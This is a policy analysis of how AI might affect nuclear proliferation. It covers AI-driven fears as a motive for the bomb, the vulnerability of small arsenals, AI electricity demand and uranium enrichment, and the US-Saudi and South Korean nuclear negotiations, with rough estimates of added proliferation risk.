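No government appears to have publicly given AI as a reason for wanting nuclear weapons. The motives Martin and colleagues reported in March 2026 were the attacks on Iran, doubts about American protection and the growth of neighbours' arsenals. Governments seldom explain secret programmes, so the lack of public statements is only modest evidence that AI plays no part. But public debate about the bomb in South Korea and Poland is unusually open, and AI would probably come up if it were already an important motive.

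### How large the advantage is so far

The clearest advantage in 2026 is in cyber operations. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. Pimpale thinks an attacker could use these to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning system, though probably not to take it over. AI also helps defenders find and repair their own flaws, so the advantage depends partly on who gets the model first and how fast they can use it.

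Drones have not always favoured the stronger side in land wars. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in land wars, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. If he is right, AI would make invasion harder, and small states would have less need for a nuclear deterrent.

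A general military advantage from AI large enough to overwhelm a well-armed state is still only a forecast. Contributors to the same collection disagree widely about the timing. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Sarah Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A government planning over ten years could reasonably prepare for any of these dates.

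The lead might also be short. Brundage argues that AI companies are far from being able to stop a determined government from stealing their models, so other states would not be far behind and would be limited mainly by computing power. According to Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), models near the frontier are good enough for the vast majority of uses, although some military tasks may need the fastest models. A state that expects to have today's best models in a year or two has less reason to spend a decade building a bomb.

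### What governments learned from Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

The closest precedent for an AI-empowered rival is the United States after 1991. Its stealth aircraft, satellites and guided bombs defeated Iraq's large army in six weeks, and no other country could match them. K. Sundarji, a former head of the Indian army, is often credited with saying that the lesson of the Gulf War was not to fight the United States without nuclear weapons. The remark shows that the idea of nuclear weapons as an equaliser was familiar in India, but it does not explain India's 1998 nuclear tests, because the programme was already decades old and India's main worries were China and Pakistan.

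North Korea's government has made the argument explicitly for more than twenty years. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, its foreign ministry said only a deterrent able to beat back an attack made with the most modern weapons could prevent war. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, the ministry said the United States had persuaded Gaddafi to disarm and then attacked him. In 2018 an American official proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. A North Korean vice-foreign minister called the comparison absurd, because Libya had only begun a programme and North Korea already had weapons.

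Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, also contrasted his country with Libya in 2011, mocking Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. Yet four years later Iran accepted strict limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Khamenei was arguing for keeping nuclear plants, and his remark did not lead directly to a bomb.

Many people draw the same lesson from Ukraine's experience, although Ukraine never controlled the Soviet weapons on its territory. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky treated nuclear weapons and membership of an alliance such as NATO as substitutes, saying he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed one or the other. He then said that Ukraine was choosing NATO and was not building a bomb.

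These statements are weaker evidence about motives than they seem. North Korea had sought the bomb for decades before the invasion of Iraq, and it had already tested one when Gaddafi fell. Officials may cite another country's defeat to justify a decision they made for other reasons. The number of new programmes is a better test, and by Jo and Gartzke's dates no state began its first programme in the 1990s, when the American lead was newest. Libya and Syria bought nuclear equipment around the end of that decade, and Iran worked on weapons until 2003. So three decades of overwhelming American superiority led a few hostile states to seek the bomb but did not start a general rush to arm.

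That record may understate how much a state's military superiority makes others want the bomb. Inspections grew stronger over the same decades, and many of the states technically able to build a bomb were American allies, so American power reassured them. A Chinese lead in AI could have a different effect, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all technically able to build a bomb and would have reason to fear that lead.

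Statistical studies support a link between conventional threats and nuclear weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke found in 2007 that states were more likely to have a programme when their rivals' conventional forces were stronger than their own. A rival's advantage in AI would widen that gap. But conventional threats are much more common than attempts to build a bomb, so even a real link predicts few attempts. Mark Bell's later tests also found that most variables of this kind add little to forecasts.

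### Which threatened states arm

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2017) explains why most threatened states do not build a bomb. They argue that a state needs both a reason to want one and an opportunity to build it. A serious threat provides the reason only if no ally reliably protects the state against it. The opportunity depends on whether the state's enemies could stop the programme by preventive war without unacceptable losses.

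A weak state without a protector tends to stay unarmed even if it badly wants a bomb, because its enemies can attack while it is still building. Iraq is the standard example. A state that is strong compared with its enemies can arm because they would suffer too much if they attacked. A weak state with a powerful ally can also get the bomb, as Pakistan did, since the ally's protection discourages attack while the state is building. But an ally can threaten to withdraw its protection if the state pursues the bomb, as the United States did with South Korea.

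In this account, an AI-empowered rival poses a greater threat to a weak state, which gives that state more reason to build a bomb. But AI also makes preventive war easier for the rival, so the weak state has less opportunity to build one. The states most frightened by AI may therefore be the least able to respond with a bomb, while rich allies with less to fear may have the best opportunity.

### Would a small arsenal survive?

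A nuclear arsenal deters a rival only if some of it is likely to survive an attack and reach its target. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that this is less certain than most people think. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and renewed the warning in 2023. In 2017 they argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.

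Pimpale draws on their finding about accuracy. An attacker that can hit within a few metres of a target can use much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader more willing to order one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could locate missiles and submarines by analysing intelligence, and that fast autonomous weapons could then attack them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that they might attack to prevent it.

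Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses a spending race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would let the leading state build huge networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

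Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, but these do not by themselves support a tenfold cut in costs. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of the companies' spending, and administration and sales about another 21 per cent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that AI would reduce production costs too, because they include engineering work and expensive parts made in small numbers. It could, but the costs of factories and materials would limit the savings.

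In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that deterrence will survive. They point out that an attacker has to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and destroy them almost simultaneously, without being able to rehearse against the real target. Defenders can respond by using cheap decoys and moving their launchers more often. Even a president who was told that AI had located every Chinese weapon would risk losing American cities if he ordered a strike and the AI was wrong.

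AI could also help states hide their weapons. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, expects AI to improve decoys and deception as well as detection, so either side's lead may be brief and hard to measure. The RAND researcher Edward Geist calls AI a potential "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

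Most of this reassurance applies to large arsenals, but a new nuclear state would have a small one, probably without missile submarines, which are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves say that American missile defence would probably work against a single long-range missile but would fail against a large salvo. Winter-Levy says a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

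Suppose an attacker has a chance f of destroying each warhead before launch and a chance m of intercepting each one that survives. If the warheads' fates are independent, the chance that at least one of n warheads gets through is

1 − [f + (1 − f) × m]^n

| Attacker's ability | 10 warheads | 50 warheads | 200 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 50%, intercepts 50% of the rest | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
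| Destroys 90%, intercepts 50% of the rest | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Destroys 99%, intercepts 90% of the rest | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The attacker's percentages are invented, but they show why AI threatens small arsenals first. Real warheads also do not survive independently of one another. One informant or broken code could expose all ten, so a small arsenal could be more fragile than the table suggests, but a decoy plan the attacker did not expect could save most of the warheads.

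The main disagreement about what an arsenal has to do is whether the risk of a few warheads getting through is enough to deter an attack. Even a 40 per cent chance of losing a city might deter most leaders. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that an attack makes no sense if even a few warheads would get through. American policy, by contrast, has long treated reducing the damage as worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that expected its enemy to take the American view would want a larger arsenal.

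Greater vulnerability could therefore lead a government either to give up on nuclear weapons or to build more of them. A government that expects the attacker's ability to stay near the middle row has reason to go from 10 warheads to 50, which would give it a usable deterrent. If it expects the bottom row, it would do better to spend the money elsewhere, because even 200 warheads would not be enough. Pimpale expects lagging nuclear states to begin by expanding their arsenals, which would add warheads without adding nuclear-armed states.

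A small nuclear state could also make retaliation more automatic. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to integrate AI in ways that risk very fast escalation. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Automatic retaliation makes a small arsenal riskier to attack, but it also increases the danger of an accident, which some governments would see as a reason not to have nuclear weapons.

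### What nuclear weapons protect

North Korea is the best evidence that a small arsenal can offset a huge difference in wealth. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, according to a figure from Winter-Levy quoted by 80,000 Hours, yet they have had little success in forcing it to change policies it cares about. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and strength usually win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side willing to accept more risk can win. On that view, a rival that used AI to double its economy would gain little power to invade a nuclear-armed state.

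North Korea is not a clean test of how well nuclear weapons protect a state. It could already do terrible damage to Seoul with artillery and ordinary missiles long before it had nuclear weapons, and China has reasons to prevent its collapse. A state without these advantages might get less protection from the same number of warheads.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented all attacks on the states that have them. In 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and India and Pakistan exchanged airstrikes. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the drone attack as part of a wider failure of deterrence. "Failure" is too strong a word when it comes to conquest, because none of these attacks threatened to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. But a government that acquired the bomb could not rely on it to stop every drone or cyberattack.

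Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence protects only a state's most important interests. Even if deterrence holds, they argue, a state with a large AI lead could win wars in third countries, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over distant territory. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

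Their argument has an implication that they do not develop: AI's effect on whether U.S. allies want nuclear weapons depends heavily on which country leads in AI. If China led, America's own territory would stay safe, but its promises to partners in Asia would become less believable, and those partners might then want their own nuclear weapons. If the United States led, its conventional protection would become stronger, and they would have less reason to seek them.

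### The years before the first weapon

A state gets none of this protection while it is still building the bomb. Secrecy reduces the danger of preventive attack but does not remove it, and an AI-empowered rival might know more about the programme and be better able to strike it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

A simple condition shows how motive and danger interact. Suppose a government gains V from having a bomb and loses L if its programme fails, including the damage from any attack. With a chance of success p, it should start only if

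p × V > (1 − p) × L

At the central success rate of 36 per cent, V has to be at least 1.8 times as large as L. If a rival's AI lowered the chance of success to 30 per cent, V would have to be at least 2.3 times as large as L, an increase of 31 per cent. So if fear of the rival raised V by only 20 per cent, the government would be less likely to start. If the rival's AI also made an attack more destructive, L would rise and discourage the attempt further.

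A slow programme may also finish too late. A government that expects a rival to have a decisive AI advantage in five years gains little from a bomb that takes eight. This limits the equaliser motive mostly to states that could build quickly, such as Japan, which already has tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards. A frightened state without a nuclear industry would do better to start building one and decide later whether to make a bomb. It would then become a threshold state without immediately attempting to build a weapon.

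Governments do not always calculate this way. Leaders who think an enemy will overthrow them whatever they do have little to lose from an attack, so L is small and even a poor chance of success may be worth taking. This is the most plausible way for AI to lead a weak, isolated state to try to build a bomb.

### Other kinds of protection

An AI-empowered rival could harm a state in several ways, and a bomb would help against only some of them.

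| What the state fears | How much a bomb would help | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or overthrow | A great deal, if enough weapons survive | A reliable ally; strong conventional forces |
| Losing distant or disputed territory | Somewhat | Drones, mines and missiles |
| Cyberattack or political manipulation | Little | Better defences; access to strong AI |
| Economic dependence | Hardly at all | Control of goods that the AI leader needs |

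A threat of nuclear retaliation for a hacked power grid or a slow loss of industry would be hard to believe, because no single event would justify it. The equaliser argument is therefore strongest if governments expect AI to make invasion easier. If they mainly fear hacking and economic decline, the bomb would be expensive and offer little protection.

An alliance is usually the cheapest alternative to building the bomb, as long as the ally's promises are credible. AI can make those promises more credible, for example by helping to defend bases and shipping. But an ally that shares its AI can also apply pressure by threatening to withdraw access in a dispute. A government that already doubts its ally may be reluctant to depend on it for AI too.

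Few states can avoid this dependence by building everything themselves, and Chatham House considers complete independence out of reach for middle powers. One of its reports, by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several countries to spread the risk. None gives a state the final control it would have over a nuclear weapon, but they address more of the harms in the table and do not invite a preventive attack.

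*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. For defence, this would mean turning available models into working drones, air defences and repair systems faster than a larger rival could. Ukraine has shown that a smaller country can do this with drones, but it has still lost territory, which suggests that such weapons don't fully substitute for a nuclear deterrent.

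Middle powers might also bargain for guaranteed access to AI. Forethought suggests giving allies "kill switches" so that they could destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off. This would give the United States a stronger reason to keep its promise. However, destroying an ally's data centres would be close to an act of war against a much stronger country, so the threat might be no more believable than a small state's nuclear threat.

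The state that leads in AI could reduce other states' motive to seek nuclear weapons by reassuring them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure foreign governments that might see its AI as a threat to their sovereignty. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, using hardware to keep the model from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing who may authorise its military use. Other governments would need some way to check these measures, and the next president might reverse those that depend on policy alone.

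In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn about a race driven by the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making American AI more resilient to attack. If other governments concluded that they could survive coming second, fewer would consider getting the bomb. But more resilient data centres would also reduce those governments' ability to threaten sabotage, which is one of the cheaper alternatives to nuclear weapons.

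### South Korea, Iran and Brazil

The equaliser argument applies very differently to an American ally, an American adversary and a non-aligned regional power.

South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy and has the skills to build a bomb, but it also has good alternatives. Its companies make memory chips that AI developers need, which gives it influence over access to AI, and its armed forces already plan conventional strikes on North Korea's missiles. The Modern War Institute says AI tracking systems could spread to South Korea. These systems could make its conventional forces a better substitute for nuclear weapons, although they might also frighten North Korea into building more.

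AI would increase South Korea's motive to seek the bomb most if China gained a clear lead and the United States seemed unable to defend its allies. The alliance would then protect South Korea less, but it would still give Washington some power to stop a nuclear programme. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Martin and colleagues that Japan would follow South Korea and Taiwan would follow Japan. This is a worst case, but it means that a small increase in South Korea's chance of starting a programme could add more than one attempt.

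Iran already faces attacks by two states with strong conventional forces and advanced AI. It has no ally that has promised to fight for it, and it can't count on access to the best American models. AI therefore gives it another reason to want a bomb, but the additional effect is probably small because Iran already has many strong reasons, including two wars over its nuclear programme. Better surveillance also makes another strike more likely to find its target, and this added danger could nearly cancel the added motive.

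Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, but its constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. The argument fails for Brazil mainly because no neighbour threatens to invade it and it faces no other threat that a bomb would offset. Brazilian leaders might worry about depending on American or Chinese AI, but a bomb would do little about that and would frighten Argentina. AI would matter only if it made an invasion or a forced change of government seem possible, and even then Brazil would have time to seek partners first.

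### How much A could change

Martin and colleagues report that more than 20 countries without nuclear weapons have energy programmes, industry and engineering skills that could let them start developing a bomb. If fear of AI raised the chance of an attempt over the decade by one percentage point in each of 20 countries, it would add 0.2 attempts to the central baseline of 1.1, an increase of 18 per cent. A rise of 20 percentage points in a single country would add the same number.

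The change is likely to differ between groups of states. The 1.1 attempts can reasonably be divided into 0.5 for adversaries of the leading AI states, mostly because of Iran, 0.4 for American allies and close partners, and 0.2 for everyone else.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries (0.5 attempts) | −10% | +10% | +25% |
| Allies and close partners (0.4) | −10% | +10% | +50% |
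| Others (0.2) | No change | +5% | +25% |
| Total attempts in the decade | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Change in A | −8% | +9% | +34% |

In the low case, the United States keeps its lead, shares AI with its allies and makes its protection more credible, while adversaries decide that a secret nuclear programme has become too dangerous. The central case assumes that fear of AI slightly outweighs these effects, so that a few more states want the bomb. The assumed increase is small because American military superiority since 1991 did not set off a wave of attempts to build the bomb, and because no government has yet publicly tied its interest in the bomb to AI.

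The high case requires AI to make conquest look easier and American promises look weaker at the same time. The largest increase is then among American allies, because they have the skills to build a bomb quickly and the most protection to lose. A sudden Chinese lead in AI, or a mistaken belief that one was coming, could produce these conditions.

These figures cover only the motive created by AI-empowered rivals, including the fear that such a rival would attack while the bomb is being built. They leave out attempts that begin because AI makes a bomb easier to build, and attempts that governments abandon because they expect inspectors or intelligence services to detect them. If 36 per cent of attempts still succeed, the central increase in attempts would add about 0.04 nuclear-armed states in a decade, and the high case about 0.13.

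## Whether AI's demand for electricity spreads enrichment

AI could also bring more states close to a bomb without making any of them want one. Data centres need electricity, some of it may come from new reactors, and most reactors run on enriched uranium. If more governments decide to enrich their own uranium, more of them will have plants that could also make weapon material. So far, AI's demand for electricity has given governments little reason to do so.

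### From data centres to reactor fuel

Data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects that share to double by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that data centres' consumption would grow from about 415 terawatt-hours a year to about 945. AI accounts for much of the growth, though data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing.

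New reactors can meet little of this demand before 2030. The AP1000, a large conventional American reactor, takes nearly a decade to build, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*. One ordered for AI in 2026 would start up in the mid-2030s, so gas, wind and solar plants will have to supply most of the growth before then.

By a rough calculation, this would add little to the demand for enrichment. If nuclear plants supplied 15 per cent of the 530 extra terawatt-hours, about their present share of data centres' power, that would take about 10 gigawatts of reactors. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 120,000 separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year, so ten gigawatts would need 1.2 million, or about 2 per cent of the roughly 60 million that the world's plants can supply. Even if reactors supplied all the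 growth, they would need only about 13 per cent of present capacity, which existing suppliers could add over the years it takes to build the reactors.

Technology companies have nonetheless signed large nuclear deals. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, once its owner restarts it. Google and Amazon signed agreements that year with the reactor developers Kairos Power and X-energy. In January 2026 Meta announced deals for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. All these projects are in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, so they cannot directly create a new threshold state.

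AI's demand for electricity could spread enrichment indirectly, through reactor fuel. Kairos, X-energy and several other developers plan to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and just under 20 per cent uranium-235. Enriching uranium to the upper end of that range takes most of the work of making it weapon grade, so a state that diverted HALEU to a secret plant could reach weapon grade much sooner than one that diverted ordinary fuel. But data centres can run on power from reactors that use ordinary fuel, such as the AP1000 and several small designs, and a country that wants HALEU could import it. The US government has invested around $3 billion in enrichment, including HALEU for export markets, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

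Most governments that want nuclear electricity do not need to enrich uranium. About thirty countries run power reactors, and fewer than half of them enrich. The United Arab Emirates is the best test of whether AI's demand for electricity spreads enrichment, because it has four large reactors and plans one of the world's biggest AI data-centre sites. It promised the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it buys its fuel abroad.

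The main argument for enriching uranium at home is security of supply. Russia is a major supplier, and American law will stop imports of its reactor fuel after 2028, leaving Western buyers to compete for what other plants produce. AI's demand for electricity adds to that competition. According to Grossi, more than 30 countries without nuclear power want to introduce it. If even a few of them came to distrust the fuel market, the number of states that enrich could rise noticeably.

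### The Saudi pact

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year civil nuclear agreement in July 2026. President Trump has said it does not allow enrichment, while Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that it does. The agreement's text defers the decision. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense, and Saudi Arabia may then enrich uranium covered by the pact only if both agree in writing. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, and the limit could rise to 20 per cent after a further study.

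The United States would not hand over centrifuge designs. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil. Saudi Arabia could still learn something about the technology from the joint study or from regulating the plant, and it might seize the plant if relations broke down. Washington has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

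If the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could reportedly enrich alone or with another partner after ten years (The Wall Street Journal, cited in Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Outsiders cannot check this claim because two letters that accompany the pact remain secret.

The pact does not require the Additional Protocol, the supplement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. A separate agreement gives them short-notice access, but only to sites where the two countries work together. One specialist at the Center on Global Energy Policy warns that the lack of access to other sites could be a fatal flaw. Another considers the risks manageable because the pact largely commits Saudi Arabia to American suppliers and gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment and reprocessing.

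AI was not among the main stated reasons for the U.S.-Saudi nuclear pact. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) cites American exports and jobs, Saudi energy needs and regional security, and does not mention AI. The Saudi energy ministry spoke of diversifying energy sources, advancing technology and attracting investment, according to Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement paving way for kingdom* (2026). However, one scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy names AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply.

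The dates also suggest that Saudi Arabia's motives for enrichment predate the AI boom. The kingdom approved its reactor plan in 2017, and in 2019, three years before ChatGPT set off the boom, its energy minister said it wanted the full fuel cycle, including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had already said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

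Fuel supply is a weak explanation for Saudi Arabia's interest in enrichment. Prestige and the option of matching Iran are more consistent with the evidence. The two planned 1.4-gigawatt reactors would need about 0.6 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that foreign plants make enough fuel for future Saudi reactors, although supporters of nuclear energy doubt that the supply will last. Saudi Arabia also wants to use its own uranium, but a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called the known deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

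As of early December 2026, the pact was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted against it, and Trump could veto such a vote, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the pact's text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the pact will enter into force but says the next Congress, which Democrats will control, could make it hard to carry out.

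### The South Korean talks

South Korea imports all the enriched fuel for its 26 power reactors. Its 2015 agreement with the United States lets it enrich uranium to below 20 per cent only if a joint commission agrees, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* explains. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process that could lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines.

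The two governments opened talks in June 2026 but have made no progress since, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*. South Korea's ambassador hopes they will resume after the two presidents meet in mid-December.

| | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors in 2026 | None | 26 |
| May it enrich under the pact now? | No | No |
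| What it would need | A two-year study, then American consent | American consent through a joint commission, or a revised agreement |
| Enrichment limit | 5%, possibly 20% later | Below 20% |
| Reprocessing | Needs American consent | Needs American consent |
| Additional Protocol | No | Yes |

South Korea has a much better commercial case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia. Its reactors need roughly 3 million separative work units a year, about 5 per cent of world capacity and enough to support a sizeable plant. President Lee Jae Myung said that 30 per cent of the country's fuel comes from Russia and that Trump had proposed a "50–50" enrichment partnership, according to The Korea Daily's *Trump proposes ‘50–50 partnership’ with South Korea on enriched uranium production*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Looks to Canadian Energy to Fuel its AI Ambitions* puts Russia's share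 of enriched-uranium imports at 48 per cent by value in 2024. Either share would justify looking for other suppliers, but not necessarily building a plant.

The argument for reprocessing is mostly about waste. Nuclear Engineering International reports that South Korea expects its spent-fuel pools to be full in 2030. Reprocessing would not eliminate the waste, and it would give South Korea separated plutonium unless the two countries agreed on a method that kept the plutonium mixed with other elements.

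AI is a more visible factor in South Korea than in Saudi Arabia, but still a small one. The Asia Pacific Foundation links nuclear fuel supply to South Korea's growing AI infrastructure, and Seoul wants HALEU for small reactors that could power data centres. But the government's main reasons for wanting to enrich uranium are spent fuel, reactor exports and dependence on imports, and it was already seeking more freedom to enrich before 2015.

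South Korean officials deny a military motive for enrichment. Wi Sung-lac, the national security adviser, called the purposes purely economic, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). The foreign ministry says submarines need a separate agreement because they use nuclear material for military purposes. The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reports that the ministry had earlier linked the enrichment talks to the submarine plan. Even if the denials are sincere, a commercial enrichment plant would let a later government build a bomb sooner if it wanted one.

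### Do civil programmes lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries that receive peaceful nuclear assistance are more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb, especially if they face military threats. The study used more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Such assistance trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and may make leaders more confident that it will work. The standard example is India, which received a reactor from Canada.

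The risk from any single agreement is small. Jo and Gartzke list 14 states that first began weapons programmes in the 1950s or later, fewer than one for every 140 agreements. The risk per country is higher because many countries signed several agreements. Some countries sought civil help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help did not create their motive.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that the link between energy programmes and weapons is overstated. An energy programme gives a state more technical ability, but it attracts foreign attention, which makes secret weapons work easier to detect. It also gives the state more to lose from sanctions, since suppliers can withhold fuel, parts and loans. When the United States pressed South Korea to drop its reprocessing plant in the 1970s, it could threaten the financing of a power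 reactor that Seoul badly wanted.

A simple count supports Miller. Of the 21 states on Jo and Gartzke's list, only Argentina and Pakistan had a power reactor running when they first began a weapons programme, although several others, including Brazil, were building one. About thirty states have run power reactors without ever building a bomb. India and Pakistan are the clearest cases of states that had power reactors before their first weapons, and neither used those reactors to make the material for them.

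Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann's agreements cover research reactors, training and fuel technology as well as power plants. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the kind of help matters most. He found that states were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, and he doubted that ordinary civil cooperation had the same effect.

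On this evidence, selling Saudi Arabia reactors and fuel would add little risk, but helping it enrich uranium would add more. Enriching at home also weakens the restraint that Miller describes, since a state that makes its own fuel has less to fear from suppliers cutting it off. Iran's stockpile came from the centrifuges at Natanz. The Bushehr power plant, which has never been the main worry, did not need them because Russia supplies its fuel.

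### More work for inspectors

An expansion of nuclear power would give the IAEA more to inspect on an already tight budget. Unfamiliar reactor designs make inspections harder. Madden, in *Viewpoint*, urges designers to plan for inspection from the start, which is cheaper than altering a finished plant.

Enrichment plants would take far more inspection time than reactors that use imported fuel, because inspectors have to measure the gas and check that the operator is not raising the enrichment level. Inspectors have less time to react at a HALEU plant, because its product is closer to weapon material.

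Unusually, the IAEA would carry out the American-Saudi safeguards agreement if its board approved, but it would have no clear right to visit an undeclared site. In South Korea, inspectors would have to check that submarine fuel did not go into weapons, even while the submarines were at sea and out of reach. No country has yet completed the special arrangement this requires, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

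More civil enrichment would also make secret plants harder to find. Suppliers would ship more centrifuge parts for lawful reasons, and more engineers would have legitimate jobs in the industry. AI that searches trade records would then raise more false alarms.

### Threshold states or nuclear-armed states

An enrichment plant could make Saudi Arabia or South Korea a threshold state, but either country would become nuclear-armed only if its government also decided to build a bomb and succeeded. If Americans ran the Saudi plant, Saudi Arabia might not even become a threshold state unless it seized the plant or learned to copy it.

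Long lead times limit the effect over the next ten years. The Saudi study would last until about the end of 2028, and negotiations and construction would follow. Even after a quick agreement with South Korea, construction would take years.

Suppose the two countries' plans, or similar ones elsewhere, would produce two more threshold states within a decade, and AI's demand for electricity is a tenth of the reason for those plans. AI would then add 0.2 threshold states. In the central baseline, the expected number of new nuclear-armed states is 0.2 across all countries except Iran, so a typical candidate's chance of getting a bomb is only a few per cent. If an enrichment plant doubled that chance from 2.5 to 5 per cent, the expected number of nuclear-armed states would rise by 0.005 (0.2 × 0.025).

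| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold states that AI's power demand adds in a decade | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rise in each one's chance of getting a bomb | – | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Nuclear-armed states added | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The high case assumes that fuel shortages lead several governments to enrich and that some of them face serious threats, which is when Fuhrmann found the greatest risk. AI's demand for electricity could also slightly reduce the number of nuclear-armed states. If it led states to buy foreign reactors and rely on imported fuel, they would have more to lose from sanctions, and Miller's argument suggests that fewer of them would try to build a bomb.

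## Putting the estimates together

Every term in the sum for N now has a range, so the ranges can be combined. Many writers list effects in both directions. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), for instance, put proliferation among the nuclear risks of commercial technology and nonproliferation among its opportunities. Allison and Herzog's appears to be the only published model that weighs the two against each other.

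### A race between hiders and detectors

The model has two indices. P measures how well a state can evade detection, and D measures how well the rest of the world can detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50. The units are abstract, and only the gap between the indices matters. Allison and Herzog call P − D the Relative Advantage Index, and a positive value means the evading state has the advantage.

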